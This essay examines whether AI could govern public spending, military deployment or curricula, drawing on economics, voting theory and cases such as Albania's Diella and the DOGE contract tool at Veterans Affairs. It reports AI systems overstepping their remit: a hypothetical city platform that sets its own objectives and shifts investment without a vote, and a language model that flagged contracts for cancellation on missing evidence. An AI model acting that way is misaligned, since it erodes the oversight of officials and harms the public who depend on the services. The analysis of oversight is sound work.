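# Could AI govern public spending, military deployment or curricula, and what would delegating such choices require?

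## How these choices are made and what delegating them means

Delegating public decisions to artificial intelligence means giving an AI system some of the power to make choices that bind a whole society, such as how much money goes to pensions, where a country sends its troops and what children learn at school. Governments already use AI for parts of this work. Finance ministries use it to screen spending requests, military staffs to draft plans, and education authorities to review teaching material. In 2025, Albania named an AI system a minister. Some politicians and scholars want to give such systems more power over the decisions themselves. Critics fear this will gradually lead to algocracy, government in which algorithms make or strongly shape public decisions.

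Dividing a welfare budget differs from ruling on one family's claim because it sets the sums and rules under which officials or machines later handle individual cases. Delegation here means giving another body or system the power to make such a choice, within stated limits and on terms that allow the power to be withdrawn. Governments routinely delegate such choices to people.

### Who decides now

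In most democracies the government proposes a budget, and only parliament can authorise the taxing and spending in it. The OECD's *Effective budget oversight*, a survey of mostly rich countries, shows that parliaments differ in how far they can change the proposal. The US Congress can change any part of the President's budget. Most other legislatures may amend only within limits, for instance without raising the deficit, and those of Canada and Ireland have no formal power to amend. Inside government, the finance ministry's budget office does much to shape the proposal. *Budget Offices and Line Ministries* (Finn, 2025) describes budget offices that once watched individual line items and now steer the overall direction of the budget, while spending ministries do more of their own planning.

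Parliament passes an appropriation, which is legal permission to spend a sum on a stated purpose. It usually leaves some choices open. In the United States an appropriation fixes an amount, a period and a purpose, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Roles in Spending* (2025) explains, and the agency chooses within those bounds. Congress may, for example, vote one sum for several competitive school-grant programmes and let the agency split it. Congress can then change that arrangement only by passing a new law, and it probably cannot require a committee to approve each use of the money.

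The American military chain of command runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commanders, who conduct operations. Congress declares war and raises armies, but may not fund them for more than two years at a time (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). The Secretary decides which units go to which commander through Joint Global Force Management, a process described by the U.S. Marine Corps. British ministers can send forces abroad without a prior vote in Parliament, under Crown powers known as the royal prerogative. The UK Parliament's *Armed Forces (Deployment Outside the UK) Bill*, a private member's bill in the 2024–26 session, proposed to require such a vote, with exemptions for emergencies and treaty obligations.

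Authority over curricula is more scattered. In England the education secretary sets a national curriculum, and in Germany each of the sixteen states writes its own. US federal law bars the national government from prescribing what schools teach, so states set standards and school districts usually choose the books. Teachers decide much of what pupils study in a given week.

No one person makes the whole choice in any of the three fields. An AI system could take over the forecast, the first draft, the ministry's proposal or the final vote, and these roles would give it very different amounts of power.

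### Five degrees of delegation

Engineers have graded automation since at least 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale from full human control to full computer control. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use five levels named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. For public decisions, it seems more useful to ask what the system contributes and what happens if the responsible official does nothing.

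Suppose a parliament has approved 900 million for school buildings and left the education minister to divide it among the north, the coast and the south.

| Degree | What the system does | What the minister does | If the minister does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Reports the state of the buildings and forecasts pupil numbers | Works out the division with officials | No money moves |
| Drafts | Writes several possible divisions, with reasons | Picks one, mixes them or starts again | No money moves |
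| Recommends a default | Fills in one division, ready for signature | Signs it, or departs from it and explains why in writing | No money moves |
| Decides subject to veto | Issues a division that takes effect after 30 days | May block it within the 30 days | The system's division takes effect |
| Decides alone | Issues a division and releases the money | Learns of it afterwards and can only ask parliament to change the law | The system's division takes effect |

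The big legal change comes when an AI system goes from recommending a default to deciding subject to veto. If the minister does nothing, the money is then spent instead of being held up. Public finance already has rules for such inaction. The OECD notes that when the German parliament fails to pass a budget in time, the government may keep spending at the level of the last approved budget.

A government can choose how much to delegate to an AI system, however capable the system is. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. A government could buy the best model on the market and use it only to provide information.

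Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to such single ladders because they imply that every gain in automation must reduce human control. He proposes separate scales for automation and human control, so that a design can score high on both. Surgical robots, for instance, let surgeons make finer incisions. The objection applies to the school fund too, since a minister who can rerun the division under ten different assumptions may steer the outcome better than one who works it out by hand from an old survey. The five degrees record who is formally allowed to do what, but not how much control the minister really has, for which there is an economic model.

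### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior and a subordinate look for a project to carry out. The superior, who has formal authority, learns the merits of all the options with probability *E*, and a higher *E* takes more effort. The subordinate learns them with probability *e*. An informed superior picks her favourite option, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth α*B* to her on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how far their aims agree. She can refuse but approves, because a project she picked blindly might turn out much worse. If neither is informed, they carry out no project.

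Her expected payoff, before the cost of her effort, is therefore *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*, and she adopts the subordinate's proposal with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If her chance of being informed is 0.2 and his is 0.9, he effectively decides in 72 cases out of 100 and she decides in 20, although she could lawfully have overruled him every time.

The gap widens as the subordinate becomes better informed. By informing herself, the superior gains (1 − α*e*)*B*, the difference between *B* and what she can expect from his proposals. With α at 0.8, that gain is 0.6*B* when he is informed half the time and only 0.24*B* when he is informed 95 per cent of the time. Checking becomes less worthwhile, so a sensible superior does less of it. She also checks less when she is overloaded or the decision is urgent. Aghion and Tirole distinguish these cases, in which the uninformed superior has no real choice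 to make, from one in which she understands a minor matter but chooses to let it pass to encourage initiative.

The reasoning mostly carries over when an AI system takes the subordinate's place. But the superior in the model knows α, whereas a minister may have little idea how closely the system's objective (the explicit or implied goal by which it ranks options) matches the government's. If she overrates the match, her trust is no longer sensible, and she may approve poor divisions for years without noticing.

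People have separated the two kinds of authority without AI. In August 2013 the House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 against British military action in Syria. The executive still had the legal power to act, but the prime minister, David Cameron, accepted the result and no action followed, as the Hansard Society's *Does Parliament decide on war?* recounts. In the United States after the Second World War, the heads of the armed services had no command authority but could influence operations through their administrative duties for the combatant commands. According to the Congressional Research Service, some ambiguity about command lasted until Congress rewrote the rules in 1986.

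An official can lose real authority well before the system has any right to decide. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, makes the general point that whoever controls which alternatives others see can shape a decision without any right to approve it. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers still sign off on decisions. Suppose the school-fund system only drafts proposals, and offers the minister three ways to divide the money, all based on pupil numbers. The minister can choose freely among them but never sees one based on roof safety.

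An official needs more than the formal power to approve decisions to keep real authority over them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says a reviewer needs adequate information, competence, time, and a practical ability to refuse. It is hard to measure whether a given minister has kept real authority. One measure is how often she overrules the system, but Aghion and Tirole warn that subordinates do not make proposals they expect to be refused, so the count could be low even if she has kept her authority. It would also be low if the system were right.

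### What a legislator can read, predict and amend

Much also depends on the type of algorithm. Suppose 60,000 of the north's 200,000 pupils are in poor buildings, as are 30,000 of the coast's 300,000 and 10,000 of the south's 100,000.

A fixed formula might share half the 900 million by total pupil numbers and half by the number of pupils in poor buildings. The north would then get 420 million, the coast 360 million and the south 120 million. Any member of parliament can read this rule, check it by hand and work out what an amendment would do. For example, sharing three quarters by total pupil numbers would take 60 million from the north and give 45 million to the coast and 15 million to the south.

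An optimiser searches for the division of a budget that scores best on a stated objective within stated limits. Suppose the objective is to move as many pupils as possible out of poor buildings, and a new school place costs 10,000 on the coast, 15,000 in the north and 20,000 in the south. The best division of 900 million spends 300 million on all 30,000 places needed on the coast, 600 million on 40,000 places in the north, and nothing in the south. The objective would fit in one line of a bill, and a member could vote for it without foreseeing that result. Parliament can still correct the result openly by guaranteeing the south a minimum. A minimum of 100 million would buy 5,000 places there and leave the north with about 6,700 fewer.

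With a trained predictor, nobody writes the rule. Programmers supply past records, perhaps twenty years of inspections and roof failures, and a training procedure adjusts the predictor's internal numbers until its estimates fit them. The government could then allocate money according to the predicted failures. Legislators can read the list of inputs and the results of accuracy tests, but except in the simplest predictors, they cannot find reasons in the internal numbers and can learn what a region will get only by running the predictor. To change the rule, parliament would have to order different data, a different quantity to predict or a different link between estimates and money, and then check the resulting allocations. The records can also reflect past inspection habits. If inspectors visited the coast twice as often as other regions, they probably recorded more defects there, and the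 coast will look riskier than it is.

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers written requests and can carry out tasks. Parliament can instruct it in ordinary words, for example to divide the fund fairly and put unsafe buildings first. Members can read that instruction and the reasons the model gives, which can make it look like the easiest of the four to govern. But those reasons may not be what produced the figures, a second run may give different figures, and what "fairly" means in practice comes largely from training that parliament did not control.

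Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, tested how much a buyer can change a model's choices by instruction alone. He put 20 business dilemmas to four models, 50 times each, first in neutral wording and then with pressures such as a looming bankruptcy. In one dilemma, contamination at a factory is still legal but rising, and the model must choose between halting production and continuing while monitoring the contamination. The open model Llama 3.1 8B, before its vendor's final round of training, abandoned the cautious option in 67 per cent of the tests where it had favoured that option under neutral wording. The version with that training did so in 9 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini in 25 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in under 2 per cent.

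These were small models and deliberately simple prompts, and a model that holds firm on food safety is little cause for concern. A second experiment bears more directly on public budgets. Park had both Llama versions rank five groups with a stake in a company's decisions. Shareholders came first in 69 per cent of runs before the final training and 28 per cent after it, while customers rose from 8 per cent to 42. A buyer of the finished model gets that ordering without having chosen it. The buyer can try to change it with prompts, but cannot retrain the model unless the vendor allows access to the model itself.

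Governments can combine the four kinds, and the order matters. If a language model drafts a formula and parliament then debates and enacts it, the formula binds the regions, and members can amend it like any other clause. If the model instead divides the money afresh each year, members can amend only the instruction it is given.

### Ends and means

Deciding how much to spend on pensions rather than schools is a choice of ends. Facts are relevant, but two well-informed people can disagree because they want different things. Picking a cement supplier is a choice of means, and once the end is settled, one can judge suppliers by price, quality and delivery. This suggests a simple division of labour in which elected officials choose the ends and machines choose the means.

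The line does not always hold. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) imagines a city that buys a single platform to coordinate traffic, energy, sanitation, policing and budgeting. Pleased with the early results, officials let it set its own intermediate objectives, balancing cost, environmental targets and performance. Over time, infrastructure investment shifts towards high-performing neighbourhoods. No single step is clearly a mistake, and the platform works as designed, but the city has changed who gets what without a vote. Santoro treats faulty calibration and data as administrative errors, but failing to decide openly how to weigh equity against efficiency as a political one. The city is hypothetical, so the example is not evidence of how often this happens. But the school-fund optimiser shows that even a simple objective can have this effect. "Most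 places for the money" sounds like a rule about means, yet it left 10,000 children in the south with nothing because building there costs more.

The first question is whether AI could come to hold authority over choices like these, either because a parliament grants it in law or because ministers stop checking the AI's recommendations before signing them. Evidence about what the systems can do and how officials behave around them can answer much of this question. The second question is under what conditions, if any, AI should hold that authority. Answering it also requires an argument about who has the right to make decisions that bind everyone else.

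## The argument that AI would decide better

The main argument for giving AI authority over public choices is that it would make them better than politicians do. The argument has four premises:

1. Some outcomes are better for the public than others.
2. Governments can measure which policies bring those outcomes about.
3. AI reaches the better outcomes more reliably than politicians.
4. Whoever reaches them more reliably should have the power to decide.

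The last premise concerns legitimacy, the right of a ruler or procedure to make binding decisions. People can accept the other three premises and still reject this one, just as a patient can think a surgeon is the best in the country and still refuse the operation. The argument can also fail at an earlier premise, if no one can say what "better" means for a whole society or if AI doesn't achieve it.

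The legal scholars Cavaliere and Romeo make perhaps the strongest version of this argument in *From Poisons to Antidotes*. They compare AI with democracy under populist pressure, not with an ideal democracy. They cite studies in which populist governments tended to curb civil liberties, become more corrupt and do worse on basic welfare than other governments. They write that an AI government could remove the need to cater to "voters' often irrational and detrimental concerns", and they expect that change to do good. One of their examples is an algorithm that estimates how likely migrants are to face torture if deported. It could show voters how many people a proposed expulsion rule would endanger, making it harder for a politician to call the rule harmless.

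Cavaliere and Romeo's actual proposal is more modest. People would define the outcomes they want, parliaments would select the issues that go to an algorithm, and both parliaments and individuals could challenge the results. They accept that algorithms would not produce better policy by themselves. These limits make the proposal safer but weaken its promise about voters, because the same voters elect the parliament that would set the goals. It also matters what "irrational" means. Good figures might correct a voter who thinks crime is rising when it is falling, but a voter who wants to keep a costly village school open may already know what it costs.

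### Why someone has to state the goal

Few people would deny that some outcomes are better than others, such as a sound school roof rather than one that collapses. But the argument that AI would decide better needs more than this, because most budgets help some people at the expense of others. To find the best budget, a system needs a way to weigh one group's gains against another's losses.

A small model shows where that information enters. A finance ministry has a total budget *B* to divide among several programmes, and programme *i* receives *x*ᵢ. Suppose its benefit to the public is *w*ᵢ ln(*x*ᵢ), where *w*ᵢ is a positive weight for the programme's importance and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns: raising a programme from 10 million to 20 million adds as much benefit as raising it from 20 million to 40 million. The ministry wants to maximise

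*w*₁ ln(*x*₁) + *w*₂ ln(*x*₂) + … , subject to *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … = *B*.

One more unit of money for programme *i* adds a benefit of about *w*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ. If this figure is higher for schools than for roads, the ministry can raise the total by moving money from roads to schools. At the best division, therefore, *w*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ has the same value in every programme. Call that value λ, so that *x*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ/λ. The sums must add up to *B*, which means that λ is the total of the weights, Σ*w*, divided by *B*. Hence

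*x*ᵢ = *B* · *w*ᵢ / Σ*w*.

Each programme's share of the money equals its share of the weights. With a budget of 100 and equal weights for pensions, schools and roads, each gets about 33. If the ministry doubles the weight on pensions, pensions get 50, and schools and roads fall to 25 each.

The computation cannot supply the weights. Any division that gives every programme something is optimal for some set of weights. A split of 70, 20 and 10, for example, is optimal if the weights are 7, 2 and 1. A minister who calls her budget optimal therefore tells parliament very little until she states the weights. The result also depends on the shape of the benefit curve. If benefits grow with the square root of spending instead of its logarithm, the shares follow the squares of the weights, and doubling the weight on pensions raises them to 67. Economists can study the shape by measuring how fast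 returns fall as a programme grows. They can also estimate how many pensioners a billion lifts out of poverty and how many children it teaches to read, but such data cannot show how many new readers are worth one pensioner lifted out of poverty.

A language model relies on its training if it isn't told how to weigh competing goals. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) had 20 models distribute tasks among the members of a simulated community. Most favoured total productivity, even though this led to severe inequality. Their allocations also shifted when the researchers limited answer length or added social pressure to the prompt, which should not happen if the allocations reflect a considered view of fairness. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) ran a related test with whole social budgets for Spain and Germany.

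Stating a goal doesn't guarantee an acceptable policy either. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, review a simulation called the AI Economist, in which artificial players gather wood and stone, build houses and pay tax. The designers told an AI planner to set tax rates that maximised total income multiplied by a measure of equality. It chose rates above 50 per cent at every income level and up to 80 per cent for people on lower incomes. Tacchetti and colleagues cite this as a warning that simulated people may not react as real ones would. The goal was also partly at fault, because it didn't rule out taxing the poor at the highest rate.

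### Taking the weights from citizens

The public is an obvious source for the weights. Suppose three citizens rank pensions, schools and roads for extra money. Anna puts pensions first, then schools, then roads. Ben's order is schools, roads, pensions, and Carla's is roads, pensions, schools. By two votes to one, they prefer pensions to schools, schools to roads, and roads to pensions, so majority voting produces no overall ranking.

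The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule for turning citizens' rankings into one consistent public ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings the citizens hold.
- If every citizen prefers one option to another, the public ranking does too.
- The public order of two options depends only on how citizens rank those two.
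- No single citizen's ranking always prevails.

The theorem is about rules, so it applies whether clerks or an AI system does the counting. More data and computing power cannot reveal a public ranking that meets all four conditions. But a government can still make public choices by giving up one of the conditions.

Practical scoring systems usually break the condition about pairs. With three options, the Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Suppose three citizens rank pensions first, schools second and roads third, and two rank schools first, roads second and pensions third. Schools win with 7 points to 6 for pensions. If roads are removed from the list, pensions beat schools by three votes to two, although nobody has changed their mind. Whoever draws up the list can therefore affect whether schools or pensions win by including or omitting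 roads. Researchers still find such rules useful. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, some have combined them with surveys of the people affected to set priorities for kidney transplants and charitable donations.

A government can also ask narrower questions. If the only issue is how much to spend on schools, and each citizen likes an amount less the further it is from her favourite, the median citizen's favourite beats every other amount in a majority vote. The ways to split a budget among three uses can rarely be lined up in a single order like this.

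Arrow's theorem also assumes that citizens give only rankings, whereas budget weights express how much more one thing matters than another. Parliament could ask every citizen to divide 100 points among the programmes and use the averages as weights. This avoids the circle, but it treats one person's point as equal to anyone else's, and it rewards exaggeration. A citizen who wants schools to get 40 and expects the average to be 30 does best by giving schools all 100 of her points. Parliaments face the same difficulties, so none of this favours politicians over machines. But someone has to choose the rule for combining views, and that choice can settle whether schools or pensions come first.

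Asking a whole population about every budget would be slow, so some researchers use language models to simulate citizens' answers. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compared the policy choices of 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults with those of simulated participants. The models could recover the main political divisions, but in the main comparisons the variance of the simulated preferences was only 0.4 to 10.5 per cent of the human figure. A budget based on the simulated answers would probably overlook many people with unusual preferences.

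*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) starts from interviews with real people. In one procedure, AI agents deliberate on participants' behalf and write a policy. In another, each participant argues with four AI agents playing other citizens. People changed their policy preferences after both, and more after the direct discussion. If people's views depend this much on how they are consulted, whoever designs the consultation partly determines the weights.

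### When a measure becomes a target

Even with agreed weights, a government has to measure progress, and its measurements may become unreliable when it uses them. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

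The school-fund formula, for example, shares out 450 million by the number of pupils in poor buildings. Before money depended on the count, inspectors had little reason to skew their ratings. Now the coast's inspectors reassess some borderline schools and raise their count of such pupils from 30,000 to 60,000, although the buildings are in no worse condition than before. The coast gains 73 million, 62 million of it from the north and 10 million from the south.

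Officials do behave like this. *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism* (König and Wenzelburger, 2021) describes a data dashboard that Milan set up to monitor the city and improve its services. Politicians interfered with it before the 2015 world's fair to make the city look good. In the AI Economist, the artificial taxpayers learned to move income from one tax year to another.

Governments had this problem long before AI, and a human minister who relies on the same figures will be misled too. AI may make it worse, because a system that searches thousands of plans for the highest score is more likely to find one that satisfies the measure but defeats its purpose. If the goal is to get pupils out of poor buildings at the lowest cost, a plan to close the buildings and teach by video would score very well. But AI could also help check the figures, for instance by comparing inspectors' ratings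 with photographs of the roofs. Regions would then have a reason to choose photographs that help their case.

### An AI-designed rule that won votes

Researchers at the AI company DeepMind tried to avoid choosing a goal themselves by training a system to win votes (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*). They had groups of four strangers play an investment game online for real money. In each round one player received 10 coins, and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins. Players decided how much to keep and how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent and was then shared out according to a redistribution rule.

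If the rule gives everyone an equal share, a player who contributes one coin gets 0.4 of a coin back, while the group receives 1.6. Players therefore gain individually by keeping their coins, but all lose if everyone does so. If the rule instead pays people strictly by what they put in, contributions rise, but the player who began with 10 coins stays far ahead. The researchers wanted a rule that players would choose over both of these.

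The researchers first trained neural networks on records of earlier games to imitate human players. They added a simple voting model in which a simulated player was more likely to vote for the rule that had paid it more in proportion to its starting coins. Another network then designed redistribution rules and learned by trial and error which ones won the most simulated votes. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play again.

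| Rival | How the rival shared the fund | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian rule | Equal shares for everyone | 66% of 776 |
| Libertarian rule | Each player's own contribution plus 60 per cent | 61% of 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian rule | In proportion to the fraction of their coins that players gave | 55% of 1,744 |
| AI rule trained on purely self-interested simulated players | Mainly to the three poorer players when starting coins were unequal | 57% of 736 |
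| Human referees | As each referee saw fit | 62% of 244 |

The winning rule mostly followed the liberal egalitarian idea of rewarding effort relative to means, but it gave almost nothing back to players who contributed less than about half their coins. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule was small and disappeared where starting coins were most unequal. The rival rule trained on self-interested players failed because it did little for the rich player, who soon stopped contributing, which left even the poorer players with less. The human referees were 61 former players with about an hour's training, who earned £2 for every vote they won.

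These results show that an AI system can find a popular rule in a small game, even against people competing for the same votes. They do not amount to a mandate, which is authority to govern that voters grant and can later withdraw. The players were voting on four more rounds of the game, and their votes only set the odds of getting each rule. They chose between two rules picked by the researchers and could not propose a third or discuss the choice with one another. They also did not know whether a person or a machine had produced each rule, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that some might have preferred a human's rule had they known. The simulated voters cared only about their own payouts, while real citizens may also vote out of party loyalty or concern for other people's rights.

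The researchers also warn that, because the method relies on simple majorities, it could favour a majority over a minority if used more widely. Their unequal games always had three poorer players and one richer one. Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several members of the original team, call training on votes "only a limited version of democracy" because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. The 2022 paper rejects "AI government" and presents its method as a research tool.

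### Later AI planners

In a follow-up experiment, described in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained an AI planner on money instead of votes. The planner hands out coins from a common pool to four players. Each player keeps some and returns the rest, which grows by 40 per cent. If players return too little, the pool runs dry and the game ends. The researchers tested four rules on 40 groups each. Groups under the AI planner earned about 150 per cent more than groups under the best hand-made rule, and shared the gains more equally. The planner was strict when the pool was low and generous when it was full. It cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only a few rounds.

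The researchers then wrote a simple rule that copied this behaviour. It paid people roughly according to what they returned until the pool was almost full, then shared equally. The rule did about as well as the planner. Koster and colleagues report that a retrained version of the planner later earned players more money than the rule, but players clearly preferred the rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. This may be partly because the researchers had explained the rule to them beforehand.

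So the planner that produced the highest total earnings was not the one the players judged best, and someone who wants AI to produce better outcomes would have to say which measure counts. The experiment also suggests that people can turn an AI planner's policy into a readable rule, which a parliament could enact like the school-fund formula.

The lessons of one game may not carry over to another. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) simulated many connected pools and found that some protective redistribution helps where local resources are scarce, which is nearly the opposite of the strictness that worked in the single pool. The study also recommends judging AI systems both on overall performance and on whether people can inspect the principles behind their decisions.

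Language models have done well as tax planners in simulated economies. Researchers usually compare their tax schedules with one based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's formulas for the best rates under given assumptions. The planner in *LLM Economist* (2025) came close to the Saez schedule on a measure of social welfare and far outperformed actual US federal rates. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports a planner that beat the Saez schedule by increasing equality with little loss of productivity.

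*LLM Economist* also simulated elections, in which 100 simulated citizens chose a planner each tax year from among candidates who published their proposed rates. The planner changed almost every year, each new one reset the taxes, and welfare rose and fell with the quality of the winner. A supporter of AI government could take this as evidence that elections get in the way of good policy, but a permanent planner is an improvement only if it is a good one, since citizens could no longer vote out a bad one after a year.

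All these studies compared their AI planners with formulas, simple rules or amateurs with an hour's training, not with a finance ministry. No planner had to deal with a lobby, a court or a recession the designers had not thought of. The studies are good evidence that AI can pursue a stated goal well in a small economy, but nobody has tested whether it would outperform politicians in a real one.

### Choices with and without an agreed standard

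Many political scientists would object that such a test is impossible for the most important decisions, because there is no agreed standard for marking the answers. König and Wenzelburger call this a lack of "ground truth". A bank can train a system to predict defaults because it knows which past borrowers repaid, but no comparable record exists of correct decisions on abortion or of the correct balance between pensions and schools. They argue that democratic politics is largely a way of finding out what the goals should be, and that people must be free to revise them. A system that optimises a goal fixed in advance, however well, does not work out what that goal should be.

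The objection applies even to capable AI. König and Wenzelburger also argue that AI's ability is limited because political situations rarely repeat, which gives a system too little to learn from. This seems less of a barrier than it was in 2021, since language models can reason about situations with no close precedent. But their advice is still hard to check when similar situations are rare. A government that goes through one banking crisis in twenty years doesn't have enough similar cases to compare the AI's record with the minister's.

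A defender of AI government could answer that disagreement does not prove there is no truth of the matter, since people also disagree about whether vaccines work. Researchers can resolve that dispute by running a trial whose result both sides would have to explain, but no such trial exists for the weights in a budget. Even if one set of weights is right, the public would have no way to confirm that the AI had found it.

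The better reply is that many public choices are about means. Once parliament has decided to put unsafe school buildings first, which roofs are likely to fail in the next five years is a factual question. A government can record predictions from an AI system and from its own inspectors, then check later which were more accurate. König and Wenzelburger accept that algorithms can help choose the means where objectives are clear and stable and similar decisions recur. Their examples include Danish municipalities that forecast how much help elderly residents will need, and a US Food and Drug Administration system that searches reports of side effects for dangers in medicines already on sale. Parliaments also give human experts a settled goal and some freedom over the means, as when they ask a central bank to keep inflation low.

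The argument from competence is most convincing here, although the goal is seldom settled in every detail. Suppose the roof predictor gives each school a risk score, and the ministry closes schools that score above some limit. Lowering the limit would catch more dangerous roofs but also close more sound schools. Better predictions reduce both missed dangers and needless closures, but they do not determine where the limit should be. Parliament could set it by deciding how many needless closures it will accept to catch one dangerous roof.

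## AI in public spending

Government purchasing seems well suited to AI, because parliament has already voted the money and officials usually know what they need. Albania has made the boldest claims for AI in this work. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, previously an assistant on the government's public services website, as a virtual minister. He said it would gradually take over public tenders, in which firms bid for government contracts, and promised that this would free them of corruption. The idea is appealing because software has no family or business ties to the bidders.

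The decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so formal authority stayed with a person and the legal change was smaller than Diella's title suggests. The government says people will still make the decisions, although Diella is to oversee technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids.

Those three tasks can settle most of a tender. If a hospital asks for a scanner with a feature that only one manufacturer offers, it has picked the winner before anyone bids. A low price ceiling can exclude every firm but one, and the evaluation covers only the firms that remain. Diella's degree of delegation therefore depends on what "oversee" means in practice. It informs if it flags unusual specifications for an official to review, and it recommends a default if it produces a ranking that an official normally signs. If no tender can go ahead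 without its clearance, it holds a veto over the officials. The five degrees don't cover this case because in them a person does the blocking.

Prosecutors have investigated the state agency that built Diella over the rigging of tenders, in a case made public in December 2025. The investigation does not show that anyone has tampered with Diella, but it suggests that attempts to rig tenders could shift to the system itself. Whoever controls its instructions and updates could favour a bidder in hundreds of tenders at once. A computer system can also record every specification and score, which would help auditors as long as someone outside the agency keeps the records.

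Russia's finance ministry has run three pilots of AI in work closer to the budget itself. A system that checks a ministry's request for money and reports to an official is at the lowest degree of delegation, and one that drafts the reply is at the next. Even these modest roles could matter, because a finance ministry trims or rejects requests that parliament never sees. If the system marks a request as poorly justified and the official drops it, no member of parliament will know to ask about it.

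### The contract review at Veterans Affairs

The best-documented case is that of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs 170 hospitals for about nine million patients and in early 2025 had roughly 90,000 contracts worth more than $67 billion. That February, President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group then run by Elon Musk, sent staff to help Veterans Affairs find cuts.

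Much of the cutting came before the AI tool. According to Fahrenthold, Nehamas and Singer-Vine's *Facing painful cuts, the VA reported dubious savings to DOGE*, DOGE staff had already drawn up a list of more than 870 contracts. The VA's leaders ordered the cancellations over their staff's objections, and on 25 February the secretary, Doug Collins, announced savings of nearly $2 billion. Within two hours, the acting head of the health service asked senior officials to reconsider, listing more than 100 cuts that could damage clinical trials, cancer care and suicide prevention. The department halted all the terminations the next morning. In early March it announced a shorter list of 585, which followed "a thorough review" of nearly 2,000 professional services contracts, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025).

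Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, joined on 17 March. He finished the first version of his tool the next day, using AI to write some of the code. His tool therefore cannot have produced the list of 585, although news reports often mention the two together.

ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces the instructions Lavingia gave the tool. It made two passes over each contract. In the first, a language model extracted the supplier, the purpose, the value and other details. In the second, the model decided whether to label the contract "munchable", meaning suitable for cancellation. Both times the code gave the model only the first 10,000 characters, a few pages of text. ProPublica notes that OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much, but Lavingia said he had to use an older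 model that the department was already paying for.

The instructions amounted to a spending policy. The model was to keep contracts for "direct patient care", such as a bedside nurse, and for consultants whose work the department could not do itself. It was to mark for cancellation anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care", any service that employees could easily take over, and diversity programmes, which the instructions did not define. Long lists named services to keep, such as audits of medical equipment and billing, and services to cancel, such as call centres, data management and recruitment. For contracts under which the department orders goods or services as it needs them, the model was to "be more aggressive about termination" unless they covered core medical services or benefits processing.

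The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases it had an outdated version of the contract, and in others it picked an irrelevant number from the page. Adding up the values would have exposed the error, because they came to about $37 billion, more than half the value of all the department's contracts. The correct figures were available in a public database. Lavingia told ProPublica that the department's staff later corrected the values.

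Other errors came from the instructions. The model flagged internet service for the department's offices because it was not clinical care and employees could probably provide it. It also flagged many audit and compliance contracts that the instructions told it to spare. It recommended cancelling a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely, on the grounds that nothing showed a link to essential care, even though it had found none of the details it was looking for.

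In that last case the model treated missing information as a reason to cancel. Its instructions also favored cancellation. They included a few clarifications based on earlier mistakes, and ProPublica found that all of them dealt with contracts the model had wrongly spared. Lavingia thought a colleague at DOGE had probably complained that the tool was not aggressive enough.

A better model could have removed some of these faults by reading each contract to the end, and the programmer could have taken the contract values from the public database. Some experts ProPublica consulted objected to using AI for the task at all. Waldo Jaquith, who had overseen technology contracts at the US Treasury, called it "absolutely the wrong tool for this". That seems too strong a judgment about reading and sorting contracts, which language models now do well.

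His objection has more force where the instructions were unclear about policy. The model flagged more than 500 contracts because employees could supposedly do the work, but the department had a hiring freeze and was planning to cut about 80,000 jobs. Moving work in-house was a decision about how to run the hospitals, and it was made in the instructions without weighing the cost. Lavingia said he did not want cuts that would force the department to hire many more people.

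### What became of the flagged contracts

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. By June 2025 ProPublica had found that at least two dozen of them, a little over 1 per cent, had been cancelled. These included contracts for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research, analysing blood samples, and providing tools to measure and improve nursing care. The true number of flagged contracts cancelled may be higher, because the department would not say what it had cancelled. The tool may not have caused these cancellations, since officials could have chosen the same contracts for other reasons.

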